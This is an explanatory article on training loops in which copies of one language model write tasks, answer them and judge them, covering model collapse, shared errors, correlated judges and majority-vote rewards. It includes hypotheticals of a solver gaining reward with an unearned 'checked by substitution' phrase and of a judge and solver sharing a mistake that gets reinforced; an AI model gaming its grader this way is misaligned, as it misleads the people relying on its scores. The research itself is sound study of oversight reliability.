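# Homogeneity risks when copies of one model play every role in a training loop

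## How one model comes to fill every role, and what might go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained one family of models on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Post-training then trains the model to answer questions, write programs or hold a conversation.

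Post-training needs tasks, answers, a way to score the answers and, for conversational skills, a user to talk to. People used to provide nearly all of this, but in some recent methods one language model does. Copies of the model write the tasks, answer them, and score the answers or play the user. The scores are then used to update the model, and the next round uses copies of the updated model. Homogeneity risks are the harms that might follow from giving every role to the same model. The loop might lose variety, reinforce mistakes that all the copies share, or settle on conventions that only the copies understand.

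### How scores change a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that pretraining sets and post-training adjusts. The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers from people or from a stronger model. Such answers are scarce for the most capable models, because no stronger model exists to imitate and expert labelling does not scale well, as Zhao, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Absolute Zero* (2025).

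Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked answers. The model samples several answers to a task, each answer is scored, and a training step changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an outside check, meaning a signal from outside the model such as an answer key, the result of running a program, or a human label. It may also come from a language model acting as judge.

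Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common version. Suppose the task is 17 × 24 and four sampled answers come out as 408, 408, 408 and 388 (the last from a dropped carry). GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each 408 gets an advantage of +0.58 and the 388 gets −1.73. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the update from going too far, training caps how much credit a single update can gain by shifting an answer's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This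 is why many loops reward the task-writing role for tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs instead, each with a better and a worse answer to the same task. For any answer, let m be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model. DPO adjusts the weights to minimise

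loss = −log σ( β × [m(better) − m(worse)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply training follows the preferences. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. DPO needs no numerical score, only a verdict on which answer wins. That verdict can come from a person, an answer key or another copy of the model.

### One turn of the loop

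In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training loop almost entirely from one model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, plays three roles under different prompts: a proposer that writes questions, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the questions and answers. The rules below come from the paper, but the question and scores are invented for illustration.

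The proposer writes "What is 17 × 24?" and the judge scores the question's quality, say 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only questions scoring at least 0.7 enter the solver's pool. The solver then answers the question several times. The judge scores each answer without an answer key, under instructions to put any calculation error at the bottom of the scale. The proposer's reward is the average of the quality score, a difficulty score (one minus the solver's average score) and a format score for putting the question in the right tags. The solver's reward is the average of the judge's score and a format score. Assuming all the formatting is right, we can compare a judge that multiplies correctly with one that drops the same carry as the stray answer did.

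| | Judge multiplies correctly | Judge drops the carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's score for each of three "408" answers | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Judge's score for the one "388" answer | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Solver's reward for "408" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Solver's reward for "388" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Proposer's reward | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In the right-hand column, training pushes the solver towards 388. It also rewards the proposer more, because the difficulty formula scores a question that the judge marks wrongly the same as a hard one. Nothing in the step counteracts this, since the judge's own reward depends only on whether its output contains exactly one properly tagged score. At the end of the turn, a single update to the shared weights changes all three roles.

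The case in the left-hand column must be the more common one, at least in the runs that Chen and colleagues reported, since the loop improved on its starting model by an average of 4.54% across a range of benchmarks. Much of the later evidence is about how often the case in the right-hand column occurs and whether it becomes more common as training goes on.

In *Absolute Zero*, a single model also proposes and solves the tasks, but the tasks are small programming puzzles and a Python interpreter replaces the judge. The interpreter runs each proposed program, records the true output and compares the solver's answer with it, so a model's mistake, such as a dropped carry, can't get into the answer key. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right.

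### Why developers build such loops, and how common they are

Human labels cost money, and for some tasks people may not be good enough graders. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) raised both problems in *J-Zero*, calling human annotation a bottleneck for systems that may eventually surpass human intelligence. Zhao and colleagues similarly argued that a superintelligent system may have little left to learn from tasks that people write.

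These are reasons to use a model as judge, but not necessarily a copy. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, gives a reason to use a copy. Its critic has the same weights as the model in training, which removes the external judge and keeps the critic's standard close to what the model can currently do. The critic compares sampled lines of reasoning in pairs, and each line's reward is an ordinary outcome reward plus a fixed multiple of its win rate.

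The idea predates the current systems. In 2022 the American company Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles. A model then chose the less harmful of two answers, a job that people did in earlier methods. In self-rewarding language models, which followed in 2024, the model scores its own answers and is trained to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Chu and colleagues warn that this could reinforce the model's biases as a judge.

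By 2025, self-judging had reached large commercial models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 "acts as its own critic" during reinforcement learning on work without a checkable answer, such as research reports, while tasks with checkable answers are used to keep the critic up to date. Some of K2's training data also came from dialogues in which simulated users filled the conversation-partner role and a language model judged the results. *DeepSeek-V4* goes further by dropping the separate reward model that earlier methods had trained on human ratings. Its developers used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. On hard-to-verify tasks, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using written marking criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. People still supplied what the developers call a minimal set of annotations.

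So self-judging is in ordinary use, but these systems also use outside checks. The fully closed loop, in which the model also writes the questions, appears here only in research on small models. It is hard to tell how close other leading laboratories come to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material and mentions crowd workers who choose between answers. Its account of the training process doesn't identify the models that wrote the data or what graded the answers.

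### How alike the copies are

Two roles are copies of one model if they have identical weights, as in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, or if they start from one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) and then train separately, as the proposer and solver do in a method called R-Zero. Only copies that train separately can drift apart. Product names don't reliably show whether two models have the same weights, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one set of weights with different safeguards.

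Models from the same family are less closely related than copies of one model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters (another word for weights) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, so neither is a copy of the other. But they share a developer, a body of training text and most of a training recipe, so their mistakes are probably related. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes another relation, inheritance, in which developers make one model by fine-tuning another or by training it on the other's outputs. Inheritance can therefore connect models that share no weights. In the paper's experiments, judges favoured models that had learned from a model related to the judge, and the bias was stronger when the relation was closer.

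These ties are easy to miss even in careful work. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a technical report on digital avatars for the TaoLive shopping service, describes unusually openly which model did what. The model in training was a Qwen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote example answers for it to imitate, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored it during reinforcement learning. A panel of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-max did the final evaluation by majority vote, with human labels to calibrate it. The developers state that the reward judge and the final panel have "zero model overlap". They do have different weights, but the reward judge was a smaller model from the same family as Pro, which both taught the Qwen model and sat on the panel that evaluated it. Pro could not decide any item alone, but Qwen3.7-max was related to the trained model, and the majority vote would not remove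 a bias that it shared with Pro.

### The suspected harms

One risk is lost variety. A proposer that gets high rewards for two-digit multiplication problems may go on to write little else, and a solver may come to phrase every answer the same way. When developers repeatedly train models on model output, rare outputs can disappear first, and then variety and quality can decline more generally. Researchers call this model collapse, and DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of its pretraining data to help avoid it.

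The 388 case is an example of entrenched shared error. The solver and the judge make the same mistake, and training turns an occasional slip into a habit. A similar problem arises in testing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the models evaluating Claude Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

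A private convention is a pattern that works because the other party responds to it, but that would be of no use to an outsider. It need not be a mistake. Suppose solvers begin to end their answers with "checked by substitution" and the judge happens to score those answers higher. The phrase could then spread whether or not the solvers checked anything. Two copies working on a long task might also drift into a shorthand. The natural test is to replace one party with a separately trained model and see what breaks.

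### What would count as evidence

To show that copies are the problem, researchers need to compare a loop of copies with a loop of different models, keeping everything else the same. To show that isolation is the problem, they need to compare a loop that has an outside check with one that doesn't, using the same models in both. Published experiments often change both the mix of models and the outside check, or change neither.

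In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) come close to a clean comparison of training with and without an outside check. They used puzzles about islanders who each always lie or always tell the truth, and had one model both solve the puzzles and verify the solutions. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, began at 31.0% accuracy. Training on its own verdicts raised that to between 40.7% and 44.8%, depending on the method, while training on an answer key raised it to 53.3%. With the larger 12B model and several rounds of feedback and revision, the gap almost closed, with 52.8% accuracy from the model's own verdicts and 53.6% from the answer key.

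Unlike the self-verifier, the answer key is unrelated to the solver and always right, and either difference could explain the 4B gap. An unrelated verifier that erred as often as Gemma did might have left the same gap. Without a third run using such a verifier, the experiment measures the value of a correct check but leaves open whether it matters that the solver and verifier are copies of the same model.

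Reinforcement learning itself may also cause narrowing. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which it narrowed a model's outputs even when the rewards were verifiable. There are therefore at least three possible explanations when a closed loop of copies ends up asking one kind of question. Dineen and colleagues suspect that the narrowing in their own experiments came from the missing check, since no rulebook or environment certifies that a question is hard. But their proposer and solver always started from the same checkpoint, so the experiments cannot show whether sameness contributed.

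Testing the effect of kinship by swapping in a different model is hard, because the new model also differs in other ways. *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of training with written marking criteria, has the right design for one role. It changes the judge and holds the data, the starting model and the training settings fixed. But a judge from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet line rewarded longer answers, and more of the trained model's outputs then ran into the length limit. *QUBRIC* did not regenerate the training data with a different teacher model because doing so was too expensive, which may partly explain why full comparisons are scarce.

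Matching the judges on accuracy would help, but overall accuracy can hide how often each judge accepts wrong answers. Suppose a solver gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and two judges each mismark 10 of the 100. An unrelated judge whose errors are spread evenly accepts 2 of the 20 wrong answers, while a copy of the solver whose errors all fall on those 20 accepts 10. Both judges are 90% accurate, but the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, is 10% for the unrelated judge and 50% for the copy. Such a difference between equally accurate judges would be evidence that using copies is itself a problem.

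## What theory predicts about lost variety and shared errors

In the simplest loop to analyse, someone fits a model to data, draws a sample from the fitted model, fits a new model to that sample, and repeats. The loop has no judge, tasks or rewards. Most of the mathematics of model collapse describes loops of this kind. Adding judges or votes changes the predictions considerably.

### How resampling uses up variety

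Let the model be a Gaussian, the bell curve that a mean and a variance describe completely. Each round draws n samples from the current curve, and their mean and variance define the next one. Variance is half the average squared difference between two random draws, which gives a quick way to work out what a round costs. Pick two of the n samples at random, allowing the same one to come up twice. With probability 1/n both picks are the same sample, and the difference is zero. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the old curve and differ by as much as such draws normally do. So on average

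new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so 100 rounds leave an average of 0.99^100, or about 37%. A few runs that keep much more variance raise this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction for a small sample, keeps the average at 100%, but the median run still falls to about 36%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, a 2024 paper on how fast this loss happens, proves that the variance goes to zero with probability one.

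The same argument works for a model that chooses among separate answers and learns by copying their frequencies. The chance that two of its answers differ is multiplied by (1 − 1/n) each round, and rare answers disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time. The model then gives it a probability of zero, so it can't come back. If no new data arrive, the loop ends with a single answer. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that each answer's chance of becoming the only one equals its starting share. Whether it is right or wrong, the 1% answer therefore has a 1% chance.

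Unlike a model that learns by counting, a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Training on one answer also shifts the probability of similar ones, so a lost answer can return. The loops in the previous section also continue from existing weights instead of fitting a new model each round, so an answer missing from one round's samples goes unreinforced but isn't erased. The loss of variance also depends heavily on sample size. With 10,000 samples a round, variance falls by only 1% over 100 rounds.

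For reasons like these, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, accept earlier findings that variance usually shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, but they found a faster kind of loss. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on small photographs, and then trained each new model only on the previous model's images. When they started from 32,768 photographs, the early models produced new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training images. The generated images still covered roughly the same range but had bunched into many small clusters within it. Entropy, which falls when a distribution becomes concentrated, tracked this change much better than variance did. The Gaussian calculation is therefore a poor guide to how soon trouble starts in a large neural network, although it isolates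 one cause.

### What keeps a loop from collapsing

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, describe the process as a random walk. Each fit misses its target by about 1/√n, where n is the sample size, and the next round takes that fit as its new target. Drawing larger samples as the loop goes on makes the steps smaller, but according to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance survives only if the sample size grows faster than linearly. Samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on only slow the loss, whereas 100, 400, 900 and so on would stop it with about 98% of the variance left.

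Keeping the old data is much cheaper. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models didn't collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The arithmetic behind this is short. With equal batches, the batch that arrives in round t makes up 1/t of the pool, so its sampling error moves the pooled mean by only 1/t as much. In units of the true variance, the squared errors add up to roughly

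(1/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds about 1.64/n. Under replacement the sum is 1/n + 1/n + 1/n and so on, without limit.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved a matching bound for the Gaussian case. If the first batch has n real samples and every later batch is synthetic, the pooled estimate keeps on average at least 1 − 2/n of the true variance, or 98% for n = 100, however long the loop runs. But accumulation only preserves what the first batch contained, so the error never drops below that batch's error. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) note in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* that the result stays worse than a model trained purely on real data.

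To correct the first batch's error, the loop needs new information from outside. Turgeman and Tirer's main result is an exact condition for this, in a setting where each new batch mixes real and synthetic samples that the training process can't tell apart. Let α be the synthetic share of the batch in a given round. The estimates converge on the truth if and only if

sum over all rounds of (1 − α) × (batch size / pool size after the batch) = ∞

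Each term is the share of fresh real information that the round adds to the pool. Any fixed real share passes the test, even 1%. The real share can also shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. With equal batches, a real share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t passes, but a share of 1/√t fails. By round 10,000, the first share is about 11% and the second is 1%.

A training loop can pass the test and still improve too slowly to be useful. While less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it would with real data alone. Above half, the error falls more slowly as the synthetic share grows. Halving it takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%. Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on mixtures of real and generated photographs. A larger real share gave better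 images, as predicted. But with a large synthetic share, the images eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

A fixed share of fresh data is less effective if the loop throws old data away. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan proved in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) that, for diffusion models, such a loop settles on one limiting distribution, which differs from the true one. Developers stop the noise-removal process slightly early to avoid numerical problems, so every round adds a little blur. With 10% fresh data, the material in the final mixture has gone through ten rounds of blurring on average. The blurring removes fine structure first and affects broad features, such as the mean, least.

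Coarse measurements, such as category counts, can miss this kind of loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on pictures of clothing and accessories, with some noise added to the synthetic examples. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but these now included noisy versions of other items, and the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

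In all these results, the damage comes from a lack of outside information. If the next model gets all its information from the last one's samples, the math is the same whether it is a copy of that model or comes from another company. A separately pretrained model would help only because it brings in what it learned elsewhere. Useful outside information can also come from a filter instead of fresh examples. Han and colleagues trained a filter on labelled data to select samples that pull the estimate back towards the truth, and proved that under their assumptions this works without the rapid growth in sample size. An outside check that only accepts or rejects a model's answers might therefore partly substitute for fresh data.

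### Chains of learners that share a prior

Sameness does matter in iterated learning, a related theory developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner starts with a prior, its expectations before it sees any data. It sees examples from the previous learner, updates its prior by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis in proportion to the updated probabilities, and produces examples for the next learner. In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that such a chain converges to the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects this result to model collapse.

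Suppose that each person writes answers either mostly as decimals or mostly as fractions, and breaks their own convention 10% of the time. Every learner has a prior of 80% for decimals and sees only one example. The first teacher uses fractions, and each learner then teaches the next. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a learner adopts decimals is 37% in the first round, 57% in the second, 68% in the third and 77% in the fifth. It then levels off at 80%, as it would have if the first teacher had used decimals, so the first teacher's convention ends up having almost no effect.

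This happens because the chain alternates between drawing data given a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis given data. Statisticians use the same alternation, called Gibbs sampling, to draw from a joint distribution. In this joint distribution, the hypotheses on their own follow the prior. This result requires every learner to use the same prior, an assumption that *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) states explicitly. Copies of one model meet it automatically. A chain of different models would settle into a distribution that depended on all their priors, so mixing models could in principle stop one model's habits from taking over.

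The result also depends on how learners choose. If the learners in the example always took the more probable hypothesis, they would follow the one example they saw, and the chain would end up evenly split between the two conventions. With a prior of 95% for decimals, the same kind of learner would choose decimals regardless of what it saw, and fractions would vanish in one round. So a loop that samples at random might reproduce the model's habits, while one that always takes the top answer could exaggerate them.

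People seem to behave roughly as the theorem predicts. In an experiment by Kalish and colleagues, chains of human learners arrived at the same simple rule, a straight line sloping upwards, within one to four generations, whatever relationship the first person had seen. Theory also suggests that chains can stop learning quickly. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) reports that in a simple model with n possible languages, learning anything new stops after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than log n.

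It is less clear how far this carries over to training. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of this kind to measure language models' priors, but also points out that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. A model in a training loop has no explicit prior, and the closest equivalent is whatever its starting weights and training method make easy to learn.

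### What a judge adds

These models leave out selection between good and bad samples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left filtered data to future work, but in the training loop a judge filters the data in every round. This is a large omission because selection changes the data much faster than random drift does, and pushes it in a particular direction.

In the earlier multiplication example, 408 outnumbered 388 by three to one. If each round trains the next model on selected answers, and the judge is twice as likely to select a 408 as a 388, the odds go from 3:1 to 6:1 to 12:1 and reach 3,072:1 after ten rounds. If the judge instead prefers 388, the wrong answer, by the same factor, 388 is ahead after two rounds and makes up 99.7% of the total after ten. Larger samples don't change either result. By comparison, sampling drift with 10,000 answers a round would remove about 0.1% of the variety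 over ten rounds.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) analyses a loop that retrains only on the outputs people pick. The average reward rises to its maximum, and the variance of the reward collapses. Some narrowing is intended, because selection is meant to remove bad answers, but a judge can also remove good ones. If two equally good explanations differ only in style and the judge favours one by 5% a round, the odds of that explanation over the other grow by a factor of about 130 over 100 rounds.

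According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), when the selector's preferences differ slightly from the user's, the true reward rises if those preferences correlate positively with it. Otherwise, it may oscillate or move away from its maximum. The correlation that matters is the one among the model's current outputs, so a judge might be useful at first, when there are many obvious mistakes to reject, and harmful later, when the remaining differences are ones it gets wrong. In a loop like *Multi-Agent Evolve*, where each update also changes the judge, testing the judge at the start guarantees even less.

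### How many votes the copies are worth

An obvious precaution is to ask several judges and average their scores. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let each of n judges have an error with variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The average of the n errors has n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms of size rv, all divided by n², so

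variance of the average = (v / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

If m judges were fully independent, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Three judges with a correlation of 0.77 count as 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent votes. Ten count as 1.26, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/0.77, or 1.3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula compares raw errors directly only if all the judges have the same error variance. The formula also measures scatter, so it cannot detect a bias that pushes every judge the same way on every item. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families counted as only 2.18 votes.

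Copies of one model make correlated errors because they share the model's bias on each question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any given question, a model's samples varied independently around its average answer, but that average was often far from the truth, and every sample shared this error. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty samples equivalent to 1.10 independent votes. Combining thirty samples reduced the error of a single sample by a median of 1.7%. If the samples had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

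*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), by the same researchers, derives a similar limit for voting on separate answers. With enough samples, the vote always returns the model's most common answer. Voting therefore makes success nearly certain on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, and failure nearly certain on one where it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, even if the other 40% of samples are correct. On this view, voting makes a model more consistent but adds no information about which answers are correct.

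### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on a majority-vote reward often recovers much of the improvement that an answer key would give, though the preceding point seems to rule this out. In this kind of training, a model answers each question several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most common one. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) propose in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it works because training depends on the whole batch of questions rather than on any individual question.

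Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to move the model's weights. A training step adds up the gradients from the whole batch and makes one change to the shared weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions' gradients. In the first batch of the main experiment, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still raised the expected score under the answer key on 82% of them.

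Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the one that an answer key would give on the same samples, and split it into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × answer-key update + misdirection

β is the shrinkage, the part of the correct update that the majority vote fails to deliver. Shrinkage only makes the step shorter, much as a lower learning rate would. Misdirection is the part at right angles to the correct update, and it moves the model somewhere else.

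How large the misdirection is depends on how vectors add up. If B vectors have a typical length s and an average alignment ρ (0 if their directions are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the squared length of their sum is

B × s² × [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

The last factor is the same one that appears in the formula for effective votes. Now suppose that a share ε of the B questions has a wrong majority answer. Apply the expression once to the errors from those questions and once to the correct gradients from all B questions, and divide. If R is the length of the misdirection relative to the correct update, then

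R² = ε × (s_e / s_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

The subscript e refers to only the right-angled part of the errors, and g refers to the correct, or "gold", gradients. ρ_e is the error coherence, the degree to which wrong labels on different questions push the model in the same direction.

In a hypothetical example, 30% of the questions have wrong labels, errors and correct gradients have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured.

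| Error coherence ρ_e | R with 256 questions | R with 10,000 questions | Limit as the batch grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the top row, the errors point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size. The correct gradients share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the batch size. A large enough batch therefore makes the errors negligible by comparison, however many there are. In the other two rows, the errors also share a direction, so their sum eventually grows as fast as that of the correct gradients. As the batch grows, R levels off at ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g) instead of falling towards zero. Wilson and colleagues call this value a floor, although R can be slightly below it for smaller batches, as in the bottom row.

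### What the gradients looked like

To test this, Wilson and colleagues used five models, three from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from Meta's Llama series. They recorded the gradient of every sampled answer so that they could compute the update under any reward from the same answers. They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

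Even two answer-key updates don't point the same way if they come from different questions. So the researchers split the questions into halves and checked whether the majority-vote update from one half matched the answer-key update from the other as closely as the two halves' answer-key updates matched each other. They also calculated a corrected cosine, which removes the noise due to the choice of questions.

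| Model | Answer key against answer key | Majority vote against answer key | Corrected cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

All the corrected values are within sampling error of 1. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1, the maximum for a true cosine.) The estimates for the Llama models are less precise and are also consistent with a true value of about 0.92 or 0.94. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average alignment between correct gradients was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. Between majority-vote errors it was 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what a random reward produces.

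These comparisons leave out questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no gradient there, although a majority vote often does. When Wilson and colleagues restored those questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine hardly changed, but R for the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors still seemed to cancel on average, but they cancelled less completely within a batch of 256.

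The most convincing test holds the number of wrong labels fixed and changes only their pattern. Using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers flipped labels either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right.

| Share of labels flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, common rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
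| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random label flips shorten the expected update without changing its direction. If each label has a probability ε of flipping, a correct answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. At 30%, the expected update is 40% of its normal length. Wilson and colleagues' estimate for 30% random flips was too noisy for them to give it an error range. With the common rule, the same share of wrong labels turned the update slightly away from the correct direction.

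Under the formula, even coherent errors cause little misdirection if they are small or lie mostly along the correct direction. This allows for the result from an off-the-shelf reward model, a separate network trained to score answers. Its errors were at least as coherent as those from the common rule, but its corrected cosine was still 0.982.

For a loop of copies, this suggests that the risk depends on the kind of mistake. Unrelated errors, such as a dropped carry in one multiplication and a misread diagram in another question, will probably cancel, but they may not if the model drops the carry in every long multiplication. A judge that prefers long or confident answers would be worse, since that preference affects every question in the batch. Wilson and colleagues didn't test a copy of the solver as judge, and the theory is not specific to copies, since an unrelated judge with a strong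 preference for long answers would also produce coherent errors. Copies become a special problem only if the judge can't detect the solver's most systematic mistakes.

### Why equal steps can end in different places

Wilson and colleagues stress that their result compares two updates to the same model at the same moment, whereas a training run is a long series of updates. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with an answer key and once with majority votes, using the same questions in the same order, and tested both models on 500 mathematics problems after 20 steps. Majority-vote training raised accuracy on single answers by 23.7 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the 26.2-point gain from the answer key. When they took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, majority-vote training raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from the answer key. Training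 on its own votes mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably.

Training on some problems did help the model with others. Of the 66 hardest problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after majority-vote training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on any of the 66, so majority-vote training can do more than repeat a model's existing answers.

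Small errors can also build up across steps. If the errors in different steps had unrelated directions, their total would grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the total grew slightly faster than that, but much more slowly than the correct signal. The researchers don't identify what caused the gap between the two runs, but it probably wasn't misdirection within single steps, because doubling the batch size didn't clearly close the gap.

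Answers also became less varied in the run that used the answer key. The share of answers agreeing with the most common one rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, while the share of questions with a correct majority stayed at around a third. This is one run of one model, but it supports the suspicion that reinforcement learning reduces variety even with a reliable outside check.

The evidence on whole runs is limited. Both runs were short, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. At step 10, agreement between the halves was so low that the researchers could not calculate a corrected cosine, and they have no explanation for the dip. After step 15, the entropy of the majority-vote model's outputs rose sharply, and they did not analyse what followed. That later period matters most for a loop meant to run for a long time, because in other experiments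 majority-vote training has first improved a model and then made it collapse.

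## How much variety the outputs of one model contain

A training loop can't reinforce answers that the model never samples, so the variety in the starting model's outputs limits what the loop can preserve or build on. Researchers measure this variety by giving a finished model the same open-ended prompt many times and comparing the answers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, did this with more than 70 models. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4 models, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. The requests include a metaphor about time, the first verse of a wedding vow and a 30-word essay on global warming. At each step, the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. This common setting excludes rare continuations, so a loop that samples without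 it may have somewhat more variety than the study measured.

### How embedding similarity works

Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, far too many for people to compare by hand across 100 prompts and 70 models. Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its training gives texts with related meanings lists that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

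similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The average score over all pairs of answers to a prompt measures how repetitive the answers are.

Topic, language, length, format and tone all affect an embedding's direction, as well as the ideas, which makes average similarity hard to interpret. For example, an embedding might have two parts at right angles, one for what all answers to a prompt have in common and one for the idea. If the common part makes up 0.7 of the squared length, two answers with unrelated ideas still have a cosine similarity of 0.7. An average of 0.85 could then mean that half the pairs share an idea and score 1, while the other half have unrelated ideas and score 0.7. It could also mean that every answer is a slightly different version of one idea.

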